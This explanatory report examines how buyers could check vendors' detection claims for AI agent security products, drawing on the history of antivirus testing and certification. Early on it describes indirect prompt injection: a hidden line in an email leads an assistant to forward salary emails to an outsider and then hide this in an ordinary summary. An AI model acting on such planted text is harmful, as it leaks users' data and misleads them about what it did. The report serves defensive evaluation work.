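# How Buyers Could Independently Verify the Claims of AI Agent Security Products

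## What AI agent security products claim and why buyers cannot easily check

AI agent security products are software sold to detect, block or limit attacks on AI agents. Vendors call them guardrails, AI firewalls, runtime security, or AI detection and response. Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 tools in the field on 20 November 2026, from prompt filters to audit logs. Several vendors advertise accuracy or detection figures of 98% or more, but there is little outside evidence for these claims. On the directory's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* page, all 17 entries are tagged "Lab: pending", which seems to be a placeholder for a test result.

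### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools, read outside content and take actions on a user's behalf. An assistant that reads the inbox, checks the calendar and sends a reply is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only drafts the reply is not.

Prompt injection is an attempt to redirect an agent with instructions placed in something it reads. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of large AI developers, the attack arises when a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The company's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text, and the model has to distinguish instructions from data. An attacker can type the instructions into the system (direct injection) or place them in content the agent retrieves,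 such as a web page or an email (indirect injection).

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message comes from a stranger and contains a hidden line telling the assistant to find emails about salaries and forward them to an outside address. If the model treats that line as an instruction, it forwards the emails and then writes an ordinary summary, so the employee notices nothing. The attack works only if the agent reads strangers' mail, has access to private messages and can send information out.

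### Where a product can sit

A vendor can try to stop that attack at several points. A prompt filter classifies text before it reaches the model. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields checks both user prompts and the documents the model will process, so it might catch the stranger's email. A gateway sits between agents and the models and tools they use, so a company can route many agents through one checkpoint. Fortinet's FortiAIGate is a gateway that screens prompts, outputs and tool calls.

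Tool-call control comes later in the sequence. *Capsule Security launches AI shield to stop rogue acts* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that Capsule Security, a Boston company, launched in September 2026. It examines each action an agent is about to take and permits, flags or blocks it. Such a product doesn't need to recognise the poisoned email if it detects that an agent given a summarising job is about to forward salary data to a stranger.

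Other products run on the user's machine as an endpoint or browser component. The antivirus maker Bitdefender released a free one for Macs, AI Guardian, which Udinmwen (2026) covered in October in *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting*. Cloud companies build protection, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, into the platforms where customers run their agents. Some vendors vet an agent's add-ons. AIR Security came out of stealth with $50 million in funding for a firewall that examines skills, plugins and tool servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*.

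The categories overlap, and the June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) covers all of them because it applies to any product that claims to reduce harm from attacks on agents. AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, is a body of vendors and testers that sets rules for conducting tests. What a product's numbers mean depends on where it acts in the system. A prompt filter's detection rate is based on pieces of text, while a tool-call control's is based on actions. A rule that forbids the assistant to email strangers has no detection rate, but it still stops the salary attack. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone because limits outside the model's reasoning hold however persuasive the injected text is.

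### What the claims leave out

Much of the marketing rests on one of three rates, which are easy to confuse.

- The detection rate is the share of attacks in a test that the product flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items or actions that it wrongly flags or blocks.
- The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the harmful outcome.

The last of these depends on the AI model as much as on the product. Suppose a tester sends 100 poisoned emails to the assistant with no product running. The model ignores 70 of them by itself, which testers call model refusal, and obeys the other 30, so the attack success rate is 30%. With the product on, it blocks 90 emails and the model obeys 3 of the 10 that get through, so the rate falls to 3%. The vendor could truthfully say that 97% of attacks failed, but the product's contribution is the drop from 30% to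 3%. A vendor could report the same 97% for a product that does nothing if the model obeyed only 3 of the 100 emails by itself.

CrowdStrike, a large endpoint security company, advertises a 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks" and a delay of 100 milliseconds or less on the product page for *Falcon Guardian*. A footnote attributes both figures to internal benchmark testing. The 99% is close to uninterpretable without a false positive rate, which the page does not give, because a product can detect more attacks by flagging more messages and would score 100% if it flagged them all. The page also omits the number of attacks in the benchmark, the share that were indirect, and whether CrowdStrike's engineers had the attacks, or near copies, while building the product. Such overlap, called test-set contamination, makes a score overstate performance on new attacks.

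The startup Straiker discloses more. *Top 7 AI Runtime Security Platforms for 2026* (Chandrasekar, 2026), a post on its blog, ranks seven products and puts Straiker's first. It reports that Straiker's product has a 98.1% detection rate at a 0.7% false positive rate, with 95% of verdicts arriving in under 300 milliseconds. Quoting the two rates together is the right practice, but the material behind them is still missing. A product with a 0.7% false positive rate on ordinary office mail could have a much higher rate on a security team's mail, where legitimate messages routinely quote attacks.

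Even a page that gives both error rates can mislead. Straiker's *AI and Agentic Threat Detection* lists 98.4% accuracy, a 0.4% false negative rate and a 1.2% false positive rate. It defines the false negative rate as the share of real attacks missed and the false positive rate as the share of benign cases flagged. Under those definitions, the three figures cannot all be correct, because accuracy would have to be between 98.8% and 99.6% whatever the mix of attacks and benign cases. The figures add up to exactly 100%, so they are almost certainly the shares of all test items that were classified correctly, missed and wrongly flagged. The page does not give the proportion of benign items, so buyers cannot calculate the real false positive rate. It would be 2.4% if half the items were benign and 12% if a tenth were.

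Other claims include no rate. CrowdStrike advertises detection of more than 200 attack techniques, and CrowdStrike's *AIDR* describes these as techniques the company tracks itself. A product may catch one example of a technique but miss most others, and the count doesn't show whether it would catch an attack that isn't on the list. Claims to cover a published risk list have the same weakness. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of the main security risks in software, has one top ten for applications built on language models and another for agents. Straiker claims "full" coverage of both. Each entry is a broad category, such as hijacking an agent's goal, that can include any number of attacks, and Straiker gives no threshold for counting a category as covered.

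Claimed delays per check range from 300 milliseconds down to five. The lowest figure comes from Lasso Security's own benchmarks, which it announced in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026). The figures are hard to compare because they depend on the hardware and the length of the text. At 300 milliseconds per check, an agent that makes 50 tool calls in a row waits 15 seconds. Lasso also said that the cost of running guardrails leads most enterprises to inspect only part of their AI traffic. Lasso has a reason to say this because it sells a cheaper guardrail, but if it is right, partial inspection greatly limits how many attacks these products catch. A product that detects 99% of attacks in the traffic it inspects, but inspects only a fifth of the traffic, catches about a fifth of all attacks.

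Vendors also contradict one another. In a ranking from May, Chandrasekar writes that CrowdStrike's product does not cover prompt injection at runtime, but CrowdStrike advertises that coverage. CrowdStrike has added features since May, which may explain part of the discrepancy. A buyer cannot resolve it by comparing the two pages.

### Ten attacks in a million documents

Suppose we take a vendor's figures at face value. A company's agents read 1,000,000 documents a day, of which 10 are poisoned. The product detects 99% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. It catches 9.9 of the 10 attacks, so about 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 legitimate documents, which is about 10,000. The share of alarms that are real is

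(attacks × detection rate) ÷ (attacks × detection rate + legitimate documents × false positive rate)

or 9.9 ÷ 10,009.8, roughly one in a thousand. If an analyst needs two minutes per alarm, clearing a day's alarms takes 333 hours. If the product blocks instead of raising an alarm, 10,000 legitimate documents a day fail to reach the agents that need them.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
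| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 98.1% | 0.7% | 9.8 | 7,000 | 0.14% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

Even perfect detection would barely change the chance that an alarm is real. That chance depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, which has to fall a thousandfold before an alarm is as likely to be real as false.

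This is an old result in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) showed it for systems that watch computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson expected that a security officer would learn to ignore all the alarms if so few were genuine.

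The figure of ten poisoned documents in a million is an assumption, and the share of alarms that are real depends on it. With 1,000 poisoned documents a day, about 9% of alarms would be real. A vendor can reduce the number of alarms by running a second, slower check on whatever the first one flags, but both checks must then catch an attack, so the combined detection rate is lower than that of either check alone. Chandrasekar estimates that false positives overwhelm a security team at a rate of about 1%, but for a company with this many documents the limit is far lower. To interpret a false positive rate, a buyer needs to know the unit it applies to (a document, a session or a tool call) and their own daily volume.

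### Why bad claims survive

Customers usually leave a product that does not work, but here they would first have to notice attacks that raised no alarm. Suppose two companies have the traffic described above, and one uses a product that detects 99% of attacks while the other uses one that detects 50%. Both get about 10,000 alarms a day. The first company's alarms include ten real attacks and the second's include five, but neither company knows that there were ten attacks that day.

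A month without known incidents does not help much either, because the product may have stopped every attack, missed every attack, or faced none. Cormac Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Chandrasekar sensibly recommends a head-to-head trial on the buyer's own traffic. Such a trial measures false positives and delay quite well, because the buyer has plenty of legitimate traffic, but it measures detection only against the attacks the buyer can supply.

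The seller knows how it built its test. George Akerlof published the standard economic model of markets where sellers know more than buyers in 1970, and Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* applied it to security products in 2001. In a simple version, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Once buyers realize this, the price drops to $1,000.

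*Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) reprints a passage that applies this to antivirus software: if users cannot tell good products from bad, they might as well pay $10 for the worse one as $20 for the better one. In agent security, the equivalent of the good car is a product from a vendor that spends heavily on catching new attacks. That vendor can advertise a 99% detection rate, but so can a rival that tested its product on easy attacks.

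Anderson adds that the people who choose security products are often not the people who suffer when they fail, and that managers buy from big names because nobody gets fired for it. Outside opinions are not always independent either. The analyst Jason English toured the booths of what he called "overfunded agentic security startups" for SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026). He disclosed that several of the vendors he covered, including Straiker, were his firm's clients.

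Ian Grigg disputes the lemons account in *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010). He argues that it requires an informed seller, and that sellers of security are as uninformed as their customers. He calls the result a market for silver bullets. He cites a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Grigg concedes that the survey does not distinguish between the two theories, because it shows only that buyers are ignorant.

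The disagreement affects which remedy would work. If sellers know how good their products are, making them disclose their test data would fix much of the problem. If they do not, someone has to produce the data first. Both seem partly true of agent security. CrowdStrike knows what is in its benchmark and its customers do not, which disclosure would fix. But no vendor knows its product's detection rate against attacks that nobody has written yet, and the only way to estimate it is to keep running new attacks against the product, preferably chosen by someone other than the vendor.

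## Antivirus tests, from fixed virus collections to live attacks

Testers have run other people's attacks against security products since the 1990s, when those products were antivirus scanners. Scanners at the time compared each file with a database of signatures, patterns taken from viruses the vendor had already analysed. Magazines and university labs tested a scanner by running it on a collection of infected files and reporting the share it flagged. Most later changes in antivirus testing affected how testers chose those files or how much of the product they tested against them.

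Large virus collections were a poor guide to what users faced. Vesselin Bontchev's *The WildList*, a critique from about 1999, put the number of known viruses at more than 43,000, but only a small share were causing infections. The rest were in researchers' collections and on websites where people traded them. A scanner could detect 99% of such a collection and still miss a virus that was spreading in the buyer's office.

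### The WildList and the VB100 award

Joe Wells, an antivirus researcher, started the WildList to record which viruses were infecting people's computers. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus vendor, dates the first list to July 1993.

1. A reporter received an infected file from a customer and identified the virus. Many reporters worked for antivirus companies or their distributors.
2. The reporter sent a monthly report to the WildList Organization, which had taken over the list from Wells. The organisation ignored any report that came without a sample.
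3. The organisation counted the reporters. A virus with two or more went into the first part of the list, which Virus Bulletin's *WildLists* treats as the definition of "In the Wild". A virus with one reporter went into a second part, which certification tests ignored.
4. A virus came off the list after eight months without a report.

The last step often failed because reporters had to say which viruses they had *not* seen in eight months, and hardly anyone could remember. Old viruses therefore stayed on the list for years. The list also showed only which viruses had turned up, not how common they were, and the WildList Organization's *The WildList* (1995) warned readers about this.

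Virus Bulletin, a magazine that also tests products, introduced its VB100 award in 1998, according to the antivirus vendor ESET (2010) in an announcement of its 60th VB100 award. To give a product the award, Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures* required it to detect every virus in the first part of the latest WildList and raise no false alarms on a set of clean files. A vendor could not withdraw a product once Virus Bulletin had accepted it for a test.

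The clean set improved the test because a scanner that flagged everything would fail VB100, where a single false alarm was enough to fail. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing lab, still runs false-alarm tests partly for this reason. Its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) describes them as necessary to stop vendors from optimising products solely for tests.

The problem was in testing detection, because vendors had the test viruses in advance. A virus reached the list only after reporters, many of them vendors' staff, had samples of it. Many vendors also received the sample collection that went with the list. AV-Comparatives explained some failed tests by pointing out that not all vendors got this collection, which implies that the others did. The list had only two or three hundred viruses, so a vendor could make sure its product detected every one before the test. Bontchev reports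 that one major vendor publicly announced that it would concentrate on these viruses and treat the others as secondary.

A score of 100% on a WildList test mostly showed that the vendor had worked through the list. This was test-set contamination that everyone had agreed to. Bontchev called the WildList a "quality equalizer", because most products in Virus Bulletin's reviews scored close to 100% and a buyer could not tell them apart. According to AV-Comparatives, most of the vendors' technical staff admitted at a 2007 workshop in Reykjavik that they liked the WildList because it made tests easy to pass and was good for marketing.

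Even a failure could be hard to interpret. Virus Bulletin once reported that Bontchev's own product had missed the listed virus One_Half, but the testers had used a variant that was not on the list. AV-Comparatives mentions other causes of failures, including temporary bugs and ten-year-old viruses that had never come off the list.

The list also missed a great deal. One virus, Groov.A, uploaded a small file to the server of Bontchev's company whenever it copied itself. The company received several hundred thousand uploads, which Bontchev took as evidence of tens of thousands of infected machines, but only two reports that included samples. Users mostly reported viruses that their antivirus product could not handle. Alan Solomon, who ran an antivirus company, showed this with the Cascade virus, which people thought was extinct because nobody was reporting it. He released a version of his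 product that could no longer remove Cascade, and many reports came in. A list of attacks on AI agents compiled from customer reports would probably miss even more, since a successful prompt injection can leave the user with nothing to report.

Bontchev proposed using the WildList only to reject products that missed listed viruses. Products that caught them all would need further tests. Virus Bulletin later adopted much the same view. Version 1 of its *VB100 Methodology* describes the award as a minimum standard and advises against using it alone to judge real-world protection. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 certification*, the requirement became detecting 99.5% of the WildList with at most 0.01% false positives. Version 1.2 of the *VB100 Methodology* adds a second source of samples, AMTSO's Real Time Threat List.

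ESET stopped entering VB100 after 22 years and 135 tests, having passed every test it entered from 2002 to 2020. That record reflects well on ESET, but an award that a competent vendor can win for 18 years in a row does little to help buyers choose between competent vendors.

### Writing new viruses, or waiting for them

In August 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports tried to measure how well antivirus products detect viruses their makers have never seen, which the WildList could not measure. Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006) reported that the magazine created 5,500 new variants from six categories of known viruses and ran them against 12 products. The consultancy Independent Security Evaluators helped build the set. Seltzer's *Ethics and Virus Testing* (2006) said that many people in the field had considered doing this but had not gone ahead.

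The magazine reasoned that a signature arrives some time after the virus does, and that until then the user depends on the product's ability to recognise new viruses. Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, made this argument in Datamation's *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's Dummy Viruses*, saying that nobody would need prediction if signatures updated instantly.

The antivirus industry objected angrily to the test. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin said that the antivirus community had always opposed creating malware for any purpose, and that there was no need to because other people were writing plenty. Vendors had a commercial interest in opposing the test, since it measured something their products did badly. David Harley (2006), an antivirus researcher, defended the industry's position in a sarcastic letter but conceded that scanners "are not so good" at unknown viruses. The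 industry also had reason to worry about safety. Bontchev had described a company where somebody downloaded a virus to test antivirus products and accidentally released it, infecting 3,500 workstations.

Other objections concerned the measurement. Wells, founder of the WildList, asked whether the altered files were still working viruses and wanted another testing body to check them, according to Sunbelt Blog's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing*. If an alteration breaks the virus, a product is right to ignore the file, but the tester records a miss. Testers can easily make the same mistake with a reworded prompt injection that no longer redirects any agent.

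ESET's *How Do You Test Anti-Virus For Unknown Virus Detection?* (2006) questioned how Consumer Reports could know that the virus variants in its test resembled the viruses people would encounter. ESET was also annoyed that the magazine had overlooked its product. On a security mailing list, one poster argued that a new virus was probably the best test of a scanner meant to detect new viruses. Drsolly (2006), in *Consumer Reports Slammed for Creating 'Test' Viruses*, replied that it was one of the worst tests, roughly equivalent to throwing dice.

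The poster seems right about the principle, and Drsolly had a point about this test. If Consumer Reports spread its 5,500 variants evenly across the six categories, each category supplied about 900. Variants with a common ancestor share code, so a product might catch or miss all 900 depending on whether it has one good rule for that ancestor. In the extreme case, the test has six independent results, so 5,500 is a misleading sample size. A tester who generates thousands of rewordings of a few prompt injections has the same problem.

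A retrospective test uses malware the vendor has not seen, without anyone having to write it. The tester stops a product's updates on, say, 1 March, collects malware that first appears later in the month, and confirms that the samples work. The tester then scans them with the version from 1 March. The vendor cannot have had the samples when it built that version. It may have had similar malware, because malware authors reuse code, but the same is true of the new malware that customers face. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Comparative Review on Windows 10 Pro 64 Bit* (2015) includes tests called RAP, for "reactive and proactive", alongside the VB100 results.

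Retrospective tests are easy to repeat because the tester keeps the frozen product and the files. A vendor who disputes a miss can ask for another run and should get the same result. But the tests are less realistic, since careful customers keep their products updated. Freezing also became harder once products began to look up files in the vendor's online database. Disconnecting the product removes part of its protection, while leaving it connected lets the vendor keep improving it during the test. Each new round also needs a new collection, because the samples are no longer unseen after the first test.

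### AMTSO and live tests

By 2007 antivirus products did more than scan files. They also blocked dangerous web addresses, checked a program's reputation and watched what it did once it ran. Tests that scanned stored files without running them missed much of this. Security Today's *Security Software Industry Takes Steps To Form Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization* (2008) says AMTSO was founded because of this mismatch between products and tests. *Founding of AMTSO*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, also says that security software had changed enormously in ten years and most tests had not kept up.

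AMTSO's founders began talking at the 2007 workshop in Iceland, continued at two industry conferences and settled the details in Bilbao in January 2008, according to Virus Bulletin's *New security software testing standards body formed* (2008). More than 40 vendor researchers and testers took part. They brought plenty of expertise, but this meant that companies with products under test were helping to write the rules. Two years later, Harley wrote in *AMTSOlutely fabulous* (2010) that people were still confused about what the organisation did and stood for.

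AMTSO's first two documents, described in eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step*, dealt with the faults of the older tests. The *Fundamental Principles of Testing* required testers to check that their samples were correctly classified as malicious, and to be open about how they tested. The other document set out best practices for dynamic testing, in which the malware runs. Both were guidelines, and AMTSO had no protocol standard for conducting tests until 2018.

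In a live whole-product test, the tester installs each product with its default settings on a clean computer connected to the internet. The tester then acts as a victim would, for example by visiting a malicious web page that is active that day, and checks whether the computer is compromised. Any part of the product may stop the attack. SE Labs' *Home Anti-Malware Protection* (2016) followed this pattern, exposing every product to the same mix of live web threats and targeted attacks.

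Such tests take a lot of time and resources, so AV-Comparatives limits its own to products in its main yearly series, according to its *Real-World Protection Tests*. They also use few cases. Microsoft (2020) reports that its product stopped 394 of 402 real-world cases, or 98%, in one round by the German lab AV-TEST. With so few cases, a true rate anywhere between about 96% and 99% would fit that result, so a rival that scored 97% might be just as good. Microsoft's product also scored 100% on the round's 20,606 samples of prevalent malware. That result is more precise, but it does little to separate the product from any other with the same score.

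Sample size matters even more for false positives. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* gives this as a reason for static scanning, because false positives usually occur in well under 0.1% of cases. If a product wrongly flags one clean file in 10,000, a test with 100 clean files has about a 1% chance of finding any errors, while a test with 100,000 would find about ten. For the company with a million documents a day, that rate would mean 100 false alarms daily.

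Live tests are also much harder to repeat than retrospective ones. A malicious page may go offline within hours or serve a different file to the next visitor, and the vendor may update its online database between two runs. To settle a dispute over a missed attack, a tester has to rely on records made at the time. Running all the products at once makes the comparison fairer, but nobody can reproduce the whole test a month later.

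### Copied labels

Static tests remained popular with the magazines that paid for them, and many used hundreds of thousands of stored files. Testers could not examine so many by hand, so they verified some and classified the rest partly by whether existing antivirus products flagged them. A product that correctly ignored a clean file could therefore lose points if enough other products had wrongly flagged that file.

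Kaspersky demonstrated this to visiting journalists in Moscow, in 2010 according to Kaspersky Lab (2015). According to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, the company created 20 harmless programs and made its own product label ten of them as malware. It then repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with many vendors' products and displays their verdicts. After ten days, other vendors were flagging all ten labelled files, with as many as 14 vendors flagging the same file. A German computer magazine had earlier done the same with a single file, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it.

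The files contained nothing malicious, so the vendors had either copied the label or used detection rules that were too aggressive. Kaspersky thought both had happened, though copying had clearly influenced some of the results. Kaspersky's post does not report verdicts on the ten unlabelled files, which would help separate the two explanations because an aggressive rule would probably have flagged some of those too. *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), on ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, called the experiment "a little suspect" and pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, which suggests those vendors were not copying everything automatically. Kaspersky admitted that other vendors' verdicts had influenced some of its own detections.

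The experiment is still good evidence that vendors' labels are not independent. When fifteen products flag the same file, 14 of them may have copied the first. Kaspersky blamed the magazines for preferring a cheap test with an impressive million samples to an expensive one with fewer, verified samples. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint post on Securelist, researchers from Kaspersky and ESET agreed that copied mistakes can seriously bias comparative tests. They recommended dynamic tests on small, properly checked sets.

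Vendors can still dispute samples that a lab has checked. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes one round in which vendors disputed 38 samples and the lab accepted 25 of the objections. All the disputed files were in a grey area between malicious and merely risky. The lab also said that vendors sometimes insist that a plainly malicious file is clean. A benchmark for agent security products would have both problems if it took its labels from existing guardrails, since a new product would get credit for repeating their errors.

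### Did laboratory scores predict infections?

In January 2013, Microsoft's free antivirus product, Security Essentials, failed to earn AV-TEST's certification for the second time, according to bit-tech's *Microsoft Security Essentials fails AV-TEST again* (2013). CDRinfo reported that it had stopped an average of 71% of zero-day attacks (those too new to have a signature), compared with an industry average of 92%. Microsoft replied that the missed samples had barely affected its customers.

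Joe Blackbird, a program manager at Microsoft, based this on telemetry, the data that products send back from customers' computers. SiliconANGLE (2013) quotes his main figure, that malware missed in the test had affected 0.0033% of customers. He also discussed a separate part of the test, in which the product missed 9% of 216,000 recent samples. According to DV Hardware, Microsoft searched for those files and found that 94% of them had not reached any customer. By these figures, the product missed about 19,400 samples, about 1,200 of which had reached a customer.

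Microsoft was right that missing malware matters more if the malware is common. AV-TEST counted misses by category, and Microsoft said it prioritised its work by the effect on customers. Buyers can learn little about users' risk from a test if most of the files a product misses never reach its users, unless those files represent others that do.

Microsoft's argument about zero-day attacks is much weaker. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *Microsoft Fails Antivirus Certification Test Again, Challenges the Results* relays the company's point that its zero-day score rested on only 100 samples. *Microsoft Security Essentials misses AV-Test Certified status* (2013) quotes Microsoft as saying that 99.997% of customers hit by a zero-day attack had not encountered any of the samples tested. But hardly anyone would encounter 100 particular files among the huge number in circulation, whether the product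 was good or bad. The value of the test depends on whether the 100 attacks resembled those that customers did encounter, and searching for the exact files cannot settle that. Malware authors can also change a file for each victim, so a file's absence from customers' computers doesn't show that the attack behind it was absent.

Researchers in Canada took a more direct approach by monitoring people's computers. They first reported the work to the industry in *Evaluating Anti-Virus Products with Field Studies* (Lalonde-Lévesque, Davis and colleagues, 2012). *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) gives a fuller account and compares the design to a clinical trial.

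Fifty people, recruited around a Montreal university campus, bought identical Windows laptops at a discount and used them as their own for four months. Each laptop ran an antivirus product from Trend Micro, and participants agreed not to install another. They came in every month, and the researchers followed a fixed procedure, using several diagnostic tools, to look for infections the product had missed. Participants who completed every session got back the price of the laptop, plus a small payment.

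The antivirus product detected 95 distinct threats on 19 of the laptops, so 38% of the participants ran into something in four months. The researchers found 20 further suspected infections. In a later analysis, Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018), in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, calculated the product's efficacy as

threats detected ÷ (threats detected + threats missed)

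which is 95 ÷ 115, or 83%. Two commercial labs had tested Trend Micro in the same period and reported 98% and 99%. On those scores the product should have missed one or two threats in a hundred, and in the field it missed about one in six.

Much of the gap depends on what counts as a threat. Twelve of the 20 misses were unwanted software and seven were adware, mostly browser toolbars and add-ons that participants had installed without realising it. The last was a fake antivirus program that demanded payment. If only the adware and the fake program count as misses, efficacy rises to 92%. Months after the trial, the same product still flagged none of the 19 files the researchers had captured. That looks more like a disagreement about whether toolbars are malicious than like slow detection. The researchers also changed their minds about two of the 20 files, which the 2013 paper had classed as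 clean.

The sample was also small. If each threat were an independent event, 95 detections out of 115 would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 75% to 88%, and the 92% figure with a rate of about 85% to 96%. Both ranges are below the lab scores. The real uncertainty is larger because the threats were not independent: one participant accounted for 28 of the 95 detections. The researchers could also count only the infections they found, and any that both they and the antivirus missed would lower the efficacy. Trend Micro paid for part of the research, which makes the unflattering result somewhat more credible.

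The participants' risk of facing an attack depended heavily on how they used their laptops. The odds were about 14 times as high for users of peer-to-peer file sharing as for non-users, although the plausible range ran from under 3 to over 70. A lab deliberately removes this variation by exposing every product to the same attacks. This makes the comparison fair, but each product's score then depends on the lab's choice of attacks instead of any particular user's habits.

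To test whether a lab's ranking of products holds in everyday use, researchers need data on many products and far more computers than a trial of one product includes. *Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems* (Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues, 2015) used data from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which checks Windows computers each month for certain common kinds of malware. The tool runs alongside the owner's antivirus product, so it can find malware that the product missed. The sample covered more than 90 million computers with antivirus software between June and September 2014.

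In any given month, between 11% and 13% of those computers were not running the software with current updates. Some users had let it expire, and others had switched it off. Across 126 countries, the average infection rate was 1.33% for computers with active, updated protection throughout the four months and 21.43% for computers without it. The second group also included computers with no antivirus software at all.

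The software probably accounts for only part of that sixteenfold difference. People who keep their antivirus product updated are likely to be careful in other ways, and some malware switches off the antivirus product, so an infection can cause the lack of protection as well as result from it. The removal tool also looks only for common malware, which antivirus products are best at catching. Still, the study suggests that keeping a product running and updated matters a great deal, which standard lab tests don't measure because they use products that are already running and updated.

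The closest test of rankings was a comparison of antivirus products by Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, which used the removal tool and data from Windows Defender, Microsoft's own antivirus product. The products ranked differently depending on users' age, gender and socio-economic status. The result deserves some caution because Microsoft competes in this market, and one of the four authors worked there and another had recently left. If it is right, no single ranking is correct for everyone, however well the lab runs its test. The best product for a student who downloads games may not be the best for an accounts department. Similarly, a company whose agents read strangers' email has reason to want separate results for that kind of traffic.

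## What certification costs and who pays for testing

Vendors often pay to have their security products tested, and what they get depends on the kind of test. In a comparative test, a lab runs several products against the same attacks and publishes a score for each, so buyers can see which did worst. A certificate shows only that a product met a fixed standard, whether barely or easily, and buyers may never learn which products failed.

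### Earning a certificate from ICSA Labs

ICSA Labs, a division of the American telecoms company Verizon, certified firewalls, antivirus scanners and other security products.

1. The lab set criteria for each type of product. A firewall had to do its basic job, keep a full log of who did what and when, and have no serious security flaws of its own.
2. The vendor submitted a product and the lab tested it.
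3. If the product failed, the vendor repaired it, often with the lab's advice, and submitted it again.
4. Once the product passed, the lab kept testing it, and the vendor had to keep passing to hold the certificate.

Only 4% of products passed at the first attempt, according to Verizon's *ICSA Labs Study Finds Majority of Security Products Do Not Perform as Intended*, which summarises 20 years of tests. Of the products that vendors resubmitted, 82% eventually passed. Of the initial failures, 78% involved the product's core function, 58% poor logging and 44% security flaws in the product itself, so many products failed in more than one way. Almost all network firewalls (97%) had at least one logging problem. Virus Bulletin's *ICSA Labs report reveals testing details* (2009) gives first-time pass rates of 27% for anti-malware products and zero for web application firewalls.

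Suppose 100 products enter this process and vendors resubmit every failure. Four pass immediately and about 79 pass later, so buyers see 83 identical certificates. Virus Bulletin defended the low first-time pass rate as a sign that the process was demanding and that the labs helped vendors improve. That seems right for logging, because a firewall that now logs every event will do so for its customers too. It is less convincing for detection, because a vendor can add detection for the attacks its product missed before the retest, much as vendors prepared for the WildList.

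A lab can avoid this by using fresh attacks each time. *ICSA Labs Certification*, a marketing page from the firewall vendor SonicWall, describes a quarterly ICSA test in which many malware samples were only hours old. SonicWall had passed ten quarters in a row. Vendors also repair products after comparative tests, as two did after the firewall test in NSS Labs' *When Firewalls Fail Gracefully*, but buyers can still see the original results of those tests.

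### A Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

Governments have a more formal system, the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Under the older American system, the Orange Book, engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA) examined products themselves. According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, an evaluation often took two to three years, and a vendor needed a government sponsor to have a product evaluated. European governments let vendors pay commercial labs to do the less demanding evaluations, and the Common Criteria adopted that model.

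*Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes the American version, which the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) ran. The NSA set up NIAP with the national standards institute.

1. The vendor writes a *security target*. This document lists the product's security functions, the environment it is meant for and the assurance level the vendor wants. The vendor can also adopt a *protection profile*, a ready-made set of requirements for that type of product.
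2. The vendor chooses an accredited lab and negotiates the fee. There were ten such labs in the United States in 2006.
3. The lab studies the vendor's documents, tests the product against the security target and writes an evaluation report, which stays confidential.
4. NIAP reviews the lab's work, publishes a summary, issues the certificate and adds the product to a public list.

The assurance level runs from 1 to 7 and measures how closely the lab examined the product. At level 1, the lab tests the product against a specification, according to GAO. Level 4 includes an independent search for obvious vulnerabilities, and level 7 requires complete confirmation of the vendor's test results. A product with a level 4 certificate is therefore not necessarily safer than one with a level 2 certificate.

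Labs tested products even at level 1, but they mostly checked that the listed functions worked as described, which is much easier than finding out whether an attacker could get around them. Critics exaggerated when they claimed the labs barely looked at the products. "You are testing the paperwork," Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007).

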